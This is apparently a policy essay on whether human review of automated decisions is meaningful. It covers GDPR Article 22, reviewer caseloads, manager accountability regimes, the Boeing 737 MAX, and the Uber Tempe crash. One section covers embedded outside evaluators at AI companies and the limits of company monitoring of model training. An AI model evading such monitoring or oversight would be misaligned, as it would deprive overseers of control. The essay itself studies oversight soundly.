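Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data, which usually require explicit consent or a law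 that serves a substantial public interest.

Unlike the AI Act's high-risk list, Article 22 does not distinguish between applications and claims. Ending Walter's care would clearly have been significant enough. Refusing AUD 250 for spoiled food is more debatable, although it decides what an insurer owes under a contract.

Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, firms can try to avoid it by having somebody sign. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, warn that most AI decisions probably involve a human somewhere and so fall outside the article. The EU's data protection authorities tried to limit this in guidelines adopted in 2018, under which a firm can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely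 applies the software's result without influencing it doesn't count.

National courts have examined what reviewers do. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

The Court of Justice considered a different kind of minimal human involvement in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrets. It argued that it had made no decision about the applicant because the bank had.

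The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no protection, because SCHUFA could withhold an explanation and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a firm actually used their data. A firm that cites trade secrets may have to show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person can see.

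The SCHUFA ruling applies most directly to insurers that buy predictions from other firms. If a European company sold insurers estimates of how long each patient needed to stay in a nursing home, and insurers nearly always stopped paying on the estimated day, the estimate would probably count as a decision. The Court's reasoning applies less directly when an insurer runs its own system, because the same firm runs the software and makes the final decision. It is then more natural to ask, as in the Uber case, whether the reviewer really did anything.

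In both situations, it is hard to prove whether the review was careful. Even careful reviewers rarely override a very accurate system, so a court that looked only at how often they agreed with it could treat carefully reviewed decisions as automated. The insurer would have a better defence if its records showed that reviewers opened the original documents and sometimes asked for more.

If the human review is only nominal, the insurer needs one of the three legal grounds for an automated decision. Two of them also require it to provide real human review on request, so an insurer that used a nominal reviewer to save money may have to pay for a second one. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that a firm could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. Paul Weiss notes that those changes are going through a separate legislative process.

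### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks laws of this kind rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials be free to override the software, and others require oversight to be "meaningful", for example by giving officials explanations or training.

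Green's first objection is that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad recommendations, they struggle to judge how good an algorithm is, and explanations don't reliably help. Letting people override an algorithm can also introduce new errors. Green cites research on bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants whom the tool rated as similarly risky.

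The second objection is that the policies do harm because they don't work. A government can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output. That makes the algorithm easier to adopt, and when it fails, the agency and the developer can blame the official. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's conclusion that the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", and call a similar practice in industry "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

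Good evidence supports the first objection, but only in a narrower form than "people can't". Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 experiments, in which humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and in cases where the AI was better than the human. Where the human was better, the combination did better than either alone. Comparing the pair with its better member is a demanding test, because the pair can fall short of that member and still do better than the human alone. Performance also depends on conditions an employer can change, such as how often reviewers encounter an error.

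The second objection depends on whether anyone notices that a human's approval was nominal. A court did in the Uber case, and Judge Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of its health plans. But both disputes reached court only because people sued, years after the systems came into use. Most people affected by a nominal review will never know it was nominal, so Green is probably right about the usual case.

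### Reviewing the system before anyone uses it

Green proposes instead that institutions scrutinise the whole arrangement before a government agency adopts it. In the first stage, the agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. In the second, the public can examine that justification, and a democratically accountable body must approve it. An agency could still use human reviewers if it had shown that they improved the results.

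Green wrote about governments, but the first stage would suit an insurer well. Before launching its system, the insurer would give reviewers a realistic workload containing known errors. If they had thirty seconds per file and caught only one wrong refusal in ten, the insurer would have to allow more time, improve the software or abandon the plan. The second stage is harder to apply, since a private insurer has no voters. The closest equivalent would be approval by an insurance regulator after a public consultation.

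The AI Act contains a weak version of this. Under Article 27, insurers that use high-risk AI for life or health insurance must assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe their human oversight and notify the authority of the results, but they don't have to test whether the oversight works or wait for the authority to approve it.

Institutional review could also become a formality. An official with hundreds of applications to approve, most of them sound, would have much the same reasons to skim as a claims reviewer. A system may also get worse after approval, so somebody has to keep watching it. Advance approval also wouldn't help an applicant whose father's diabetes had ended up in the wrong record.

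Other researchers accept much of Green's evidence but think the duty can be made effective. Johann Laux, a legal scholar, argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that institutions should plan for supervisors who are sometimes incompetent or badly motivated, as democracies do with officials. Laux's principles include requiring supervisors to give reasons, limiting how long they hold the role, having several people decide together and letting courts review the results. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. They therefore treat oversight as one safety measure among several, and offer a template for organisations to document who monitors what and how those people can intervene.

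Both sides want evidence and neither trusts a lone reviewer, so they differ mainly over what should happen when the evidence is missing. Under Green's proposal, the agency couldn't use the system. Under the AI Act, it can go ahead once it has assigned a suitable person and met the other requirements, and it may be years before anyone finds out whether that person catches any errors. Green's rule seems better for decisions as serious as Walter's, where a test with planted errors would be a small burden compared with the harm. For small claims that an insurer can easily correct, the burden of requiring approval in advance would probably outweigh the benefit.

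### Staffing, time, pay and targets

An insurer could appoint an experienced reviewer, train them thoroughly, let them reverse any recommendation and then assign them 960 files in an eight-hour day, which leaves thirty seconds for each. Article 26 doesn't set a maximum caseload or a minimum time per file, mention output targets, or forbid insurers to pay reviewers by the file. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the developer's oversight measures.

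A regulator could still reasonably argue that a reviewer with thirty seconds to review a decision lacks "the necessary support", or that one who risks dismissal for missing a target has no real authority. But the duties don't start before December 2027, and no court can rule on either argument until someone brings a case under them. Insurers have little reason to adopt an expensive interpretation before then.

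The EU does set a precise requirement for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This sets a minimum number of reviewers but not the time they must take. The US limit of 100 cervical smears a day shows that a regulator can also limit workload.

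A developer could make a caseload limit binding under the present text by putting it in the instructions for use. Article 14 lets the developer specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the instructions. If the instructions limited each reviewer to 80 files a day, an insurer that assigned 960 would be in breach. The deployer's freedom to organise its resources would let it choose how to meet the limit, but probably not exceed it. Developers have a commercial reason to omit such a limit, because a product with one would need 12 times as many reviewers as a rival's. An insurer that built its own system would write its own instructions, so it could leave the limit out.

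Guidance from 2025 and 2026 has done little to fill the gap. The Commission's draft guidelines deal with classification, and its promised guidelines on deployers' duties would be the natural place to address caseloads. Technical standards, still to come, are meant mainly to help developers comply. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU's own institutions, published a paper on human oversight in September 2025, but the paper doesn't bind insurers. Gaube and colleagues include available time among the factors an organisation must get right, but don't say how much is enough.

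The closest thing to a rule about resources applies to developers of general-purpose AI models rather than deployers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the EU's voluntary code for these developers. Those covered by the code's safety commitments must give the people responsible for managing the most serious risks enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a healthy attitude to risk. Similar wording for deployers would at least oblige an insurer to explain how handling 960 files a day leaves enough time to review each one.

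Until such a rule exists, an insurer has to decide for itself what the necessary support is, and it would be wise to keep evidence for its decision. It could plant errors in files and test the same reviewers at several workloads. If they caught most of the errors at 80 files a day and hardly any at 960, the insurer could defend the lower workload to a regulator but not the higher one.

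## Holding managers and firms to account in safety-critical sectors

The AI Act doesn't stop an insurer from giving each reviewer 960 files a day. Some industries deal with this kind of problem by making a named manager, or the firm itself, answer for how work is organised. Managers set staffing and targets, and they are responsible for so many decisions that even a low error rate produces many errors. If an AI errs once in 10,000 decisions, a manager whose department decides a million claims a year has to answer for about 100 errors a year.

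| Regime | Who answers | For what | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers Regime | A named senior manager | Taking reasonable steps to prevent the firm's breaches | Fine, ban from the industry |
| US market access rule | The broker, whose chief executive signs a yearly certificate | Automatic limits on trading orders | Fine, censure |
| US responsible corporate officer doctrine | An executive with power to prevent the violation | Preventing it or promptly correcting it | Fine, up to a year in prison |
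| Aviation's accountable manager | One executive of the airline or repair firm | Funding and running the operation safely | Loss of the firm's licence |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | An authorised company | How the vehicle drives itself | Fine, loss of authorisation |
| California's SB 1120 | The insurer, acting through a clinician | An individual medical decision | Regulator's fines |
| Assessors at AI companies | Nobody, by law | Whatever the company agreed to | Bad publicity |

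### Senior managers in British finance

Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime in 2016, after regulators had struggled to show which executives were responsible for their banks' failures in the financial crisis. It has covered insurers since December 2018. The regime is run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. A regulator normally has to approve each senior manager before they start the job, and the firm must file a statement of what that manager is responsible for.

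A regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in the part of the business the manager ran and the manager didn't take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Under the original law, managers would have had to prove they had acted reasonably, but Parliament changed this in 2016, so the regulator must now prove that they didn't. Fines have no upper limit, and the FCA's rules forbid firms from paying a manager's fine.

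Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, was the first manager to be penalised under the conduct rules for senior managers, according to the law firm Linklaters. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by a supplier, and many customers then couldn't use their accounts. MoneyAge's *Former TSB chief information officer fined by PRA* reports that Abarca hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its supplier adequately. The main complaint of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) was that he had accepted the supplier's assurance that it was ready without finding out enough about the basis for it. The PRA fined him £81,620, while the bank's own fines came to nearly £49 million.

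A manager could easily make Abarca's mistake with AI. If they buy a claims system and accept the developer's figure for its error rate, or assume that reviewers catch 80% of its errors, they are relying on someone else's assurance about something the firm could test.

A second case on reasonable steps concerned Iain Hunter of Wyelands Bank. The PRA fined him £119,000 over breaches of the limits on lending to connected borrowers and over poor record-keeping. It only censured the bank, which was winding down and short of funds, according to Linklaters' *New SMCR fine*. Hunter had at various times done some or all of the work of the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief finance officer. JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary, points out that in cases about systems and controls, responsibility is unlikely to rest with one senior manager.

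Most penalties for senior people in finance are for something other than poor oversight. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes a trend of cases about managers who failed to disclose important information to the regulator. VinciWorks' *One week, two FCA bans* covers three people banned in August 2026, all for dishonesty or lack of integrity. These cases may make managers more honest with regulators, but they give little guidance to a manager deciding whether thirty seconds is enough to review a claim.

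Most of the evidence that the regime changes conduct comes from the people it covers. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, around 95% of the firms it surveyed said it had improved individuals' behaviour, though firms have some reason to tell their regulator this. A commentator quoted by the compliance publication GRIP thinks boards lose interest when they hear about company fines but listen when their own money or career is at risk. That is plausible, but nobody has measured whether customers are harmed less as a result.

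The UK government is now cutting the regime back and, in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), shares the regulators' ambition to halve the administrative burden. It intends to let firms make some appointments by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval. It also plans to repeal the statutory requirement that firms certify every year the fitness of more junior staff whose work could seriously harm customers. Regulators could then write lighter rules of their own. The duty to take reasonable steps would remain, and managers appointed by notification would have the same duties as the others.

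The regulators could make some of these changes on their own, and most of those took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). The others need legislation. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that the Financial Services and Markets Bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords, and that lawyers expected it to become law by the end of the year.

### Knight Capital

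American regulators put more trust in automatic controls. Under the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, a broker with direct access to a stock exchange must have software that blocks erroneous orders and orders beyond preset limits. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

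Knight Capital's trading failure on 1 August 2012 shows why a person watching a screen isn't enough. The firm's router, the program that sends orders to the market, still contained an old function that nobody was meant to use. According to the SEC (2013), Knight had moved a piece of code in 2005, which left this function unable to tell when an order had been filled. In July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, which set the function off. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

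Knight relied on people to monitor its exposure, without automated alerts, and WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists this among the firm's failures. One account had a position limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, so the recipients probably had no reason to treat them as urgent. The firm also lacked adequate written procedures for responding to a serious incident.

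The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, and made it hire an independent consultant. The case counts against the theory that firms check properly once they bear enough of the harm. Knight bore nearly all of the loss from its own error, and the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that it ended up on the edge of bankruptcy. Yet before the error, Knight had not asked what would happen if its router malfunctioned. In its yearly review, it had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended.

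The chief executive's certificate was also deficient, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule instead of stating that the firm's controls complied. In a later case, the SEC charged the head of a Utah broker who had signed the certificate without being familiar with the rule or knowing who at the firm was responsible for following it. Patel's *SEC Settles Charges against Broker-Dealer Personnel for Violating Market Structure Rules* reports that this was the first time the SEC had charged a chief executive over the certificate. FindKnowDo's *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* reports that another firm paid $12.5 million after setting its limits so high that they were useless.

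So nominal review can happen at the top of a firm too, for much the same reasons.

### Executives who can be guilty without knowing

US food and drug law is harsher. In late 1971 inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The FDA wrote to Acme's president, John Park. He asked the company's lawyers, who told him the local manager was dealing with the problem. In March 1972 inspectors found rodents there again. Prosecutors charged both Acme and Park.

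Park argued that he had delegated sanitation to dependable people. But the FDA had written to him in 1970 about similar conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse, and he conceded that the same system was responsible for both. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions. It held that an executive is guilty if his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent a violation, or to correct it promptly, and he failed to do so. Prosecutors don't have to show that the executive knew about the violation, but he can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

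The penalty for a first offence is now a fine and up to a year in prison. In 2010, eggs from an Iowa company, Quality Egg, caused a salmonella outbreak. A judge sentenced the company's owner and his son to three months in prison each, although prosecutors accepted that nobody at the company had known the eggs were contaminated. An appeal court upheld the sentences in 2016, noting that the two men had known of earlier positive tests on their farms and done too little about them.

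Park's rule suits AI supervision in one respect, because a manager can't escape liability by staying ignorant of what reviewers do, and ignoring a warning makes the manager's position worse. The rule covers medical devices, including many diagnostic AI systems, but not insurance decisions.

Prosecutors rarely use the responsible corporate officer doctrine, and there is no good evidence that it deters misconduct. In 2007, three executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers to the misleading marketing of the drug and agreed to pay a total of $34.5 million. In 2020, the company pleaded guilty to further federal crimes committed between 2007 and 2017. The earlier penalties evidently didn't reform Purdue, although they may have made executives elsewhere more careful.

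### The accountable manager and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airline or aircraft repair firm in Europe must appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that the firm can pay for everything the safety rules require. US rules similarly describe an "accountable executive" as the person who controls the money and the staff. This definition usefully excludes a safety officer who has to ask somebody else for more inspectors, even one with a senior title. The usual sanction is against the firm, which can lose its licence to operate. Aviation has become extremely safe under this system, but better engines, better training and careful accident investigation also helped, so one can't say how much accountable managers contributed.

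The Boeing 737 MAX is a better test of what happens to supervisors under pressure, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. The FAA lets approved manufacturers certify parts of a design on its behalf. The employees who do this act for the regulator, but the manufacturer pays and manages them, and it loses money when they refuse approval.

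Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software Boeing had added to the plane repeatedly pushed its nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA.

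Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, and 39% of those who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure, while 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave managers a strong reason to play down anything new about how the plane flew. The survey doesn't prove that pressure caused any particular omission, since an employee may instead have failed to see that the test mattered.

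In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each of the company employees who do certification work on its behalf and give them FAA advisers to consult. These employees can also speak to the FAA directly. A manager who interferes with their work is personally liable to a civil penalty, and the firm can be punished too. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about critical safety features. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like the one that failed.

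The results so far are mixed. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its certification staff in a way that reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking that decides who is laid off first. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of safety violations. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the certification staff, who had decided that a 737 MAX did not comply, to approve it so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

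The employee's refusal in that case is encouraging, despite the employer's pressure. The FAA had approved the employee, who could call the agency directly. Claims reviewers at insurers seldom have a comparable regulator to call.

### Self-driving cars in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the opposite approach and relieves the person in the driving seat of the job. While an authorised car is driving itself, that person can't be prosecuted for how it drives. They must still be fit to take over, and they remain responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts. If the car signals them to take over, they have a set period to do so before the protection ends.

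An authorised company, typically the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for the driving instead. It must show that it has the money and competence to do the job, and must keep the car driving as safely as a careful and competent human would. A regulator can fine the company, order it to fix a problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime, with heavier sentences if somebody dies or is seriously injured, and prosecutors can charge managers as well as the company. Separate insurance rules determine who pays for a crash.

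To qualify as self-driving, a car must be safe without anyone monitoring it so that they can step in immediately. A car that needs constant human attention counts as driver assistance, and its driver stays responsible for everything. The Act makes it an offence to market such a car as self-driving, so a firm can't tell drivers they needn't pay attention and then blame them when they don't. An equivalent rule for insurance would make a firm either give its reviewers a real role in the decisions or accept that the decisions are automated.

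Most of the Act has yet to take practical effect. The government announced in June 2025 that it would allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026 and implement the full regime in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the driver's protection won't apply until 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how authorised companies behave.

US regulators are concentrating on the vehicle. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal road safety agency wants to set tests of how self-driving cars behave, and to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. The agency has also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. Nobody could expect a passenger to supervise a car without a brake pedal, so this change would make it simpler to decide who is responsible.

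### Laws that require a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. Any AI tool the insurer uses must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and can't rely solely on group data. State regulators can inspect the tool and impose fines.

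Other states have followed. Texas has barred automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part, since September 2025. From July 2026, Arizona's law requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgement. State laws like these generally don't apply to private Medicare plans such as Frances Walter's, but since 2024 federal rules have required that those plans, too, consider each patient's circumstances.

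These laws place a legal duty on the insurer, but the person they add to the process is another front-line supervisor. They set no minimum review time or maximum caseload, so Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, would have met the requirement that a physician decide. The requirement to consider the individual patient matters more because it would have been harder for those doctors to meet, and a regulator can check it against the log of what the doctor opened.

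There is little public evidence yet on whether SB 1120 has changed how often insurers wrongly refuse care. To find out, a regulator could compare how long reviewers spent on files before and after January 2025, and have independent doctors review a sample of the refusals. A law modeled on Britain's would also identify the executive who set the caseload.

### Outside assessors at AI companies

No regulator has inspectors permanently stationed at the companies that build the most advanced AI. In the autumn of 2026, two of these companies voluntarily began letting in outside assessors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders want this access. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. But a dangerous model may do harm while the company is still training it or using it internally, and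 much of the risk depends on whether the company's own monitoring works.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like an employee's. The six METR staff have company equipment, desks and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what falls into them.

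In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused a House of Commons committee's request for the full report, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

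The arrangement has still given the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same document, it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models at issue were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. That METR published this disagreement suggests its role was more than symbolic.

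OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and can tell the public what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though an OpenAI board committee receives the unredacted report.

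Outside assessors find it even harder to talk to employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The founder of another research group told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen access over time.

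Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. For anyone studying economic pressure, the rule about employees is the worst of the restrictions, because the Boeing survey and the NaviHealth accounts came from staff, and employees who fear for their jobs are unlikely to speak through an approved list.

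Anthropic has compared its assessors to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large US banks. The comparison is flattering:

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Law | The company's consent | The company's consent |
| Scope | Any record the examiner needs | Similar to internal risk assessors | Selected models and tests, for six weeks |
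| Publication | Findings on a bank stay confidential | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions, on released models only |
| Can order changes | Yes, through the agency | No | No |

The assessors publish more than examiners do, so outsiders can at least see that a disagreement exists. But when an examiner finds a serious problem, the examiner's agency can compel the bank to fix it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a related complaint about the evaluators as a group, many of which share funders and former colleagues with the industry and with each other.

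Gyges is right about authority. Companies can also pick their examiners. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing in September. But METR's testers found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI said in October that it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, so the claim that outside assessors make no difference goes too far.

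Legal powers don't guarantee a tough examiner either. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government's auditors repeated their concern that the FDIC, a banking agency, doesn't require the staff who supervise a bank to rotate, so they may come to see things as the bank does. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* covers a senator's call to reverse new policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank. An AI company's assessors have stronger reasons to become sympathetic, because they depend on the company's goodwill for every extension of access. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

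### Scapegoats, paperwork and rare penalties

Naming a manager as accountable can simply move the moral crumple zone from the operator to the manager. In the Boeing 737 MAX case, for example, the only person prosecutors put on trial was Mark Forkner, a technical pilot accused of misleading the FAA about the software. A jury acquitted him in 2022, and no senior executive faced criminal charges.

The British regime guards against scapegoating by making the firm record each manager's responsibilities in advance and by requiring proof that the manager acted unreasonably. Park's rule has a weaker safeguard, the defence of powerlessness. The aviation definition protects best, because the person it holds accountable controls the money and so isn't powerless. A head of AI oversight who can't hire reviewers or change their targets is the wrong person for an insurer to name.

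The objection about paperwork has the most evidence behind it. Firms told the UK government that yearly recertification had required thousands of individual assessments, and several called the certificate a formality, as Knight's was. A manager who fears blame will want documents that prove diligence, and keeping a training record is easier than checking well.

Regulators can discourage token oversight by asking firms for evidence that is hard to produce without properly reviewing the AI's decisions. The best candidate is the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch at their normal workload. A head of claims who has never measured this share would have to explain why, whereas one who has measured it and acted on the result has taken a step that a court could recognise as reasonable.

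Good people may also refuse a post in which they could lose their savings or career. Some respondents to the UK consultation had a similar worry, that cutting the number of senior posts would put too much responsibility on the people in those that remained. The fear is more reasonable where the law punishes bad outcomes regardless of fault than where managers only have a duty to take reasonable steps, because even a very accurate AI will make a few terrible mistakes. If someone turns down the job because the firm won't pay for enough reviewers, the refusal may be the firm's most useful warning that its oversight is understaffed.

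The rarity of penalties is a more serious weakness. Suppose a head of claims would have a one in ten chance of a £100,000 fine if thirty-second reviews caused a scandal. The expected fine is £10,000, less than the bonus many such managers could earn for keeping costs down. Abarca was fined about five years after the failure, by which time most managers would have moved to another job. Investigations, publicity and the threat of a ban add to the deterrent, but only if managers believe that the regulator will notice.

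Making smaller consequences quicker and more certain would probably help more than larger penalties, which few managers could pay and courts would be reluctant to impose. US laboratories must retrain a screener who fails the smear-reading test twice, whether or not anyone is to blame. An insurance regulator could similarly suspend a firm's permission to refuse claims with AI whenever its reviewers catch too few planted errors, and restore it once they do better. The manager would then lose the savings from automation within weeks, which is a more believable threat than a fine five years later.

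## Dividing liability between supervisor, deployer and developer

Fines and suspensions may change how a firm behaves, but they rarely compensate anyone it has harmed. The victim usually has to sue, and somebody must decide how to divide the loss among the supervisor, the deployer and the developer. Two fatal car crashes led to very different answers, although in both the person who should have been watching the road was looking at a phone or searching for one.

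### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. Uber had built the driving system and was testing it, so the company was both developer and deployer.

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's own data:

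| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and held back the brakes for one second |
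| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was crossing the road. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. The car gave Vasquez no warning when the delay began. Once a collision was unavoidable, the system wouldn't brake hard to reduce the impact.

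The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever it drove the car, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

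Uber was therefore relying on Vasquez in the situations its software handled worst. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

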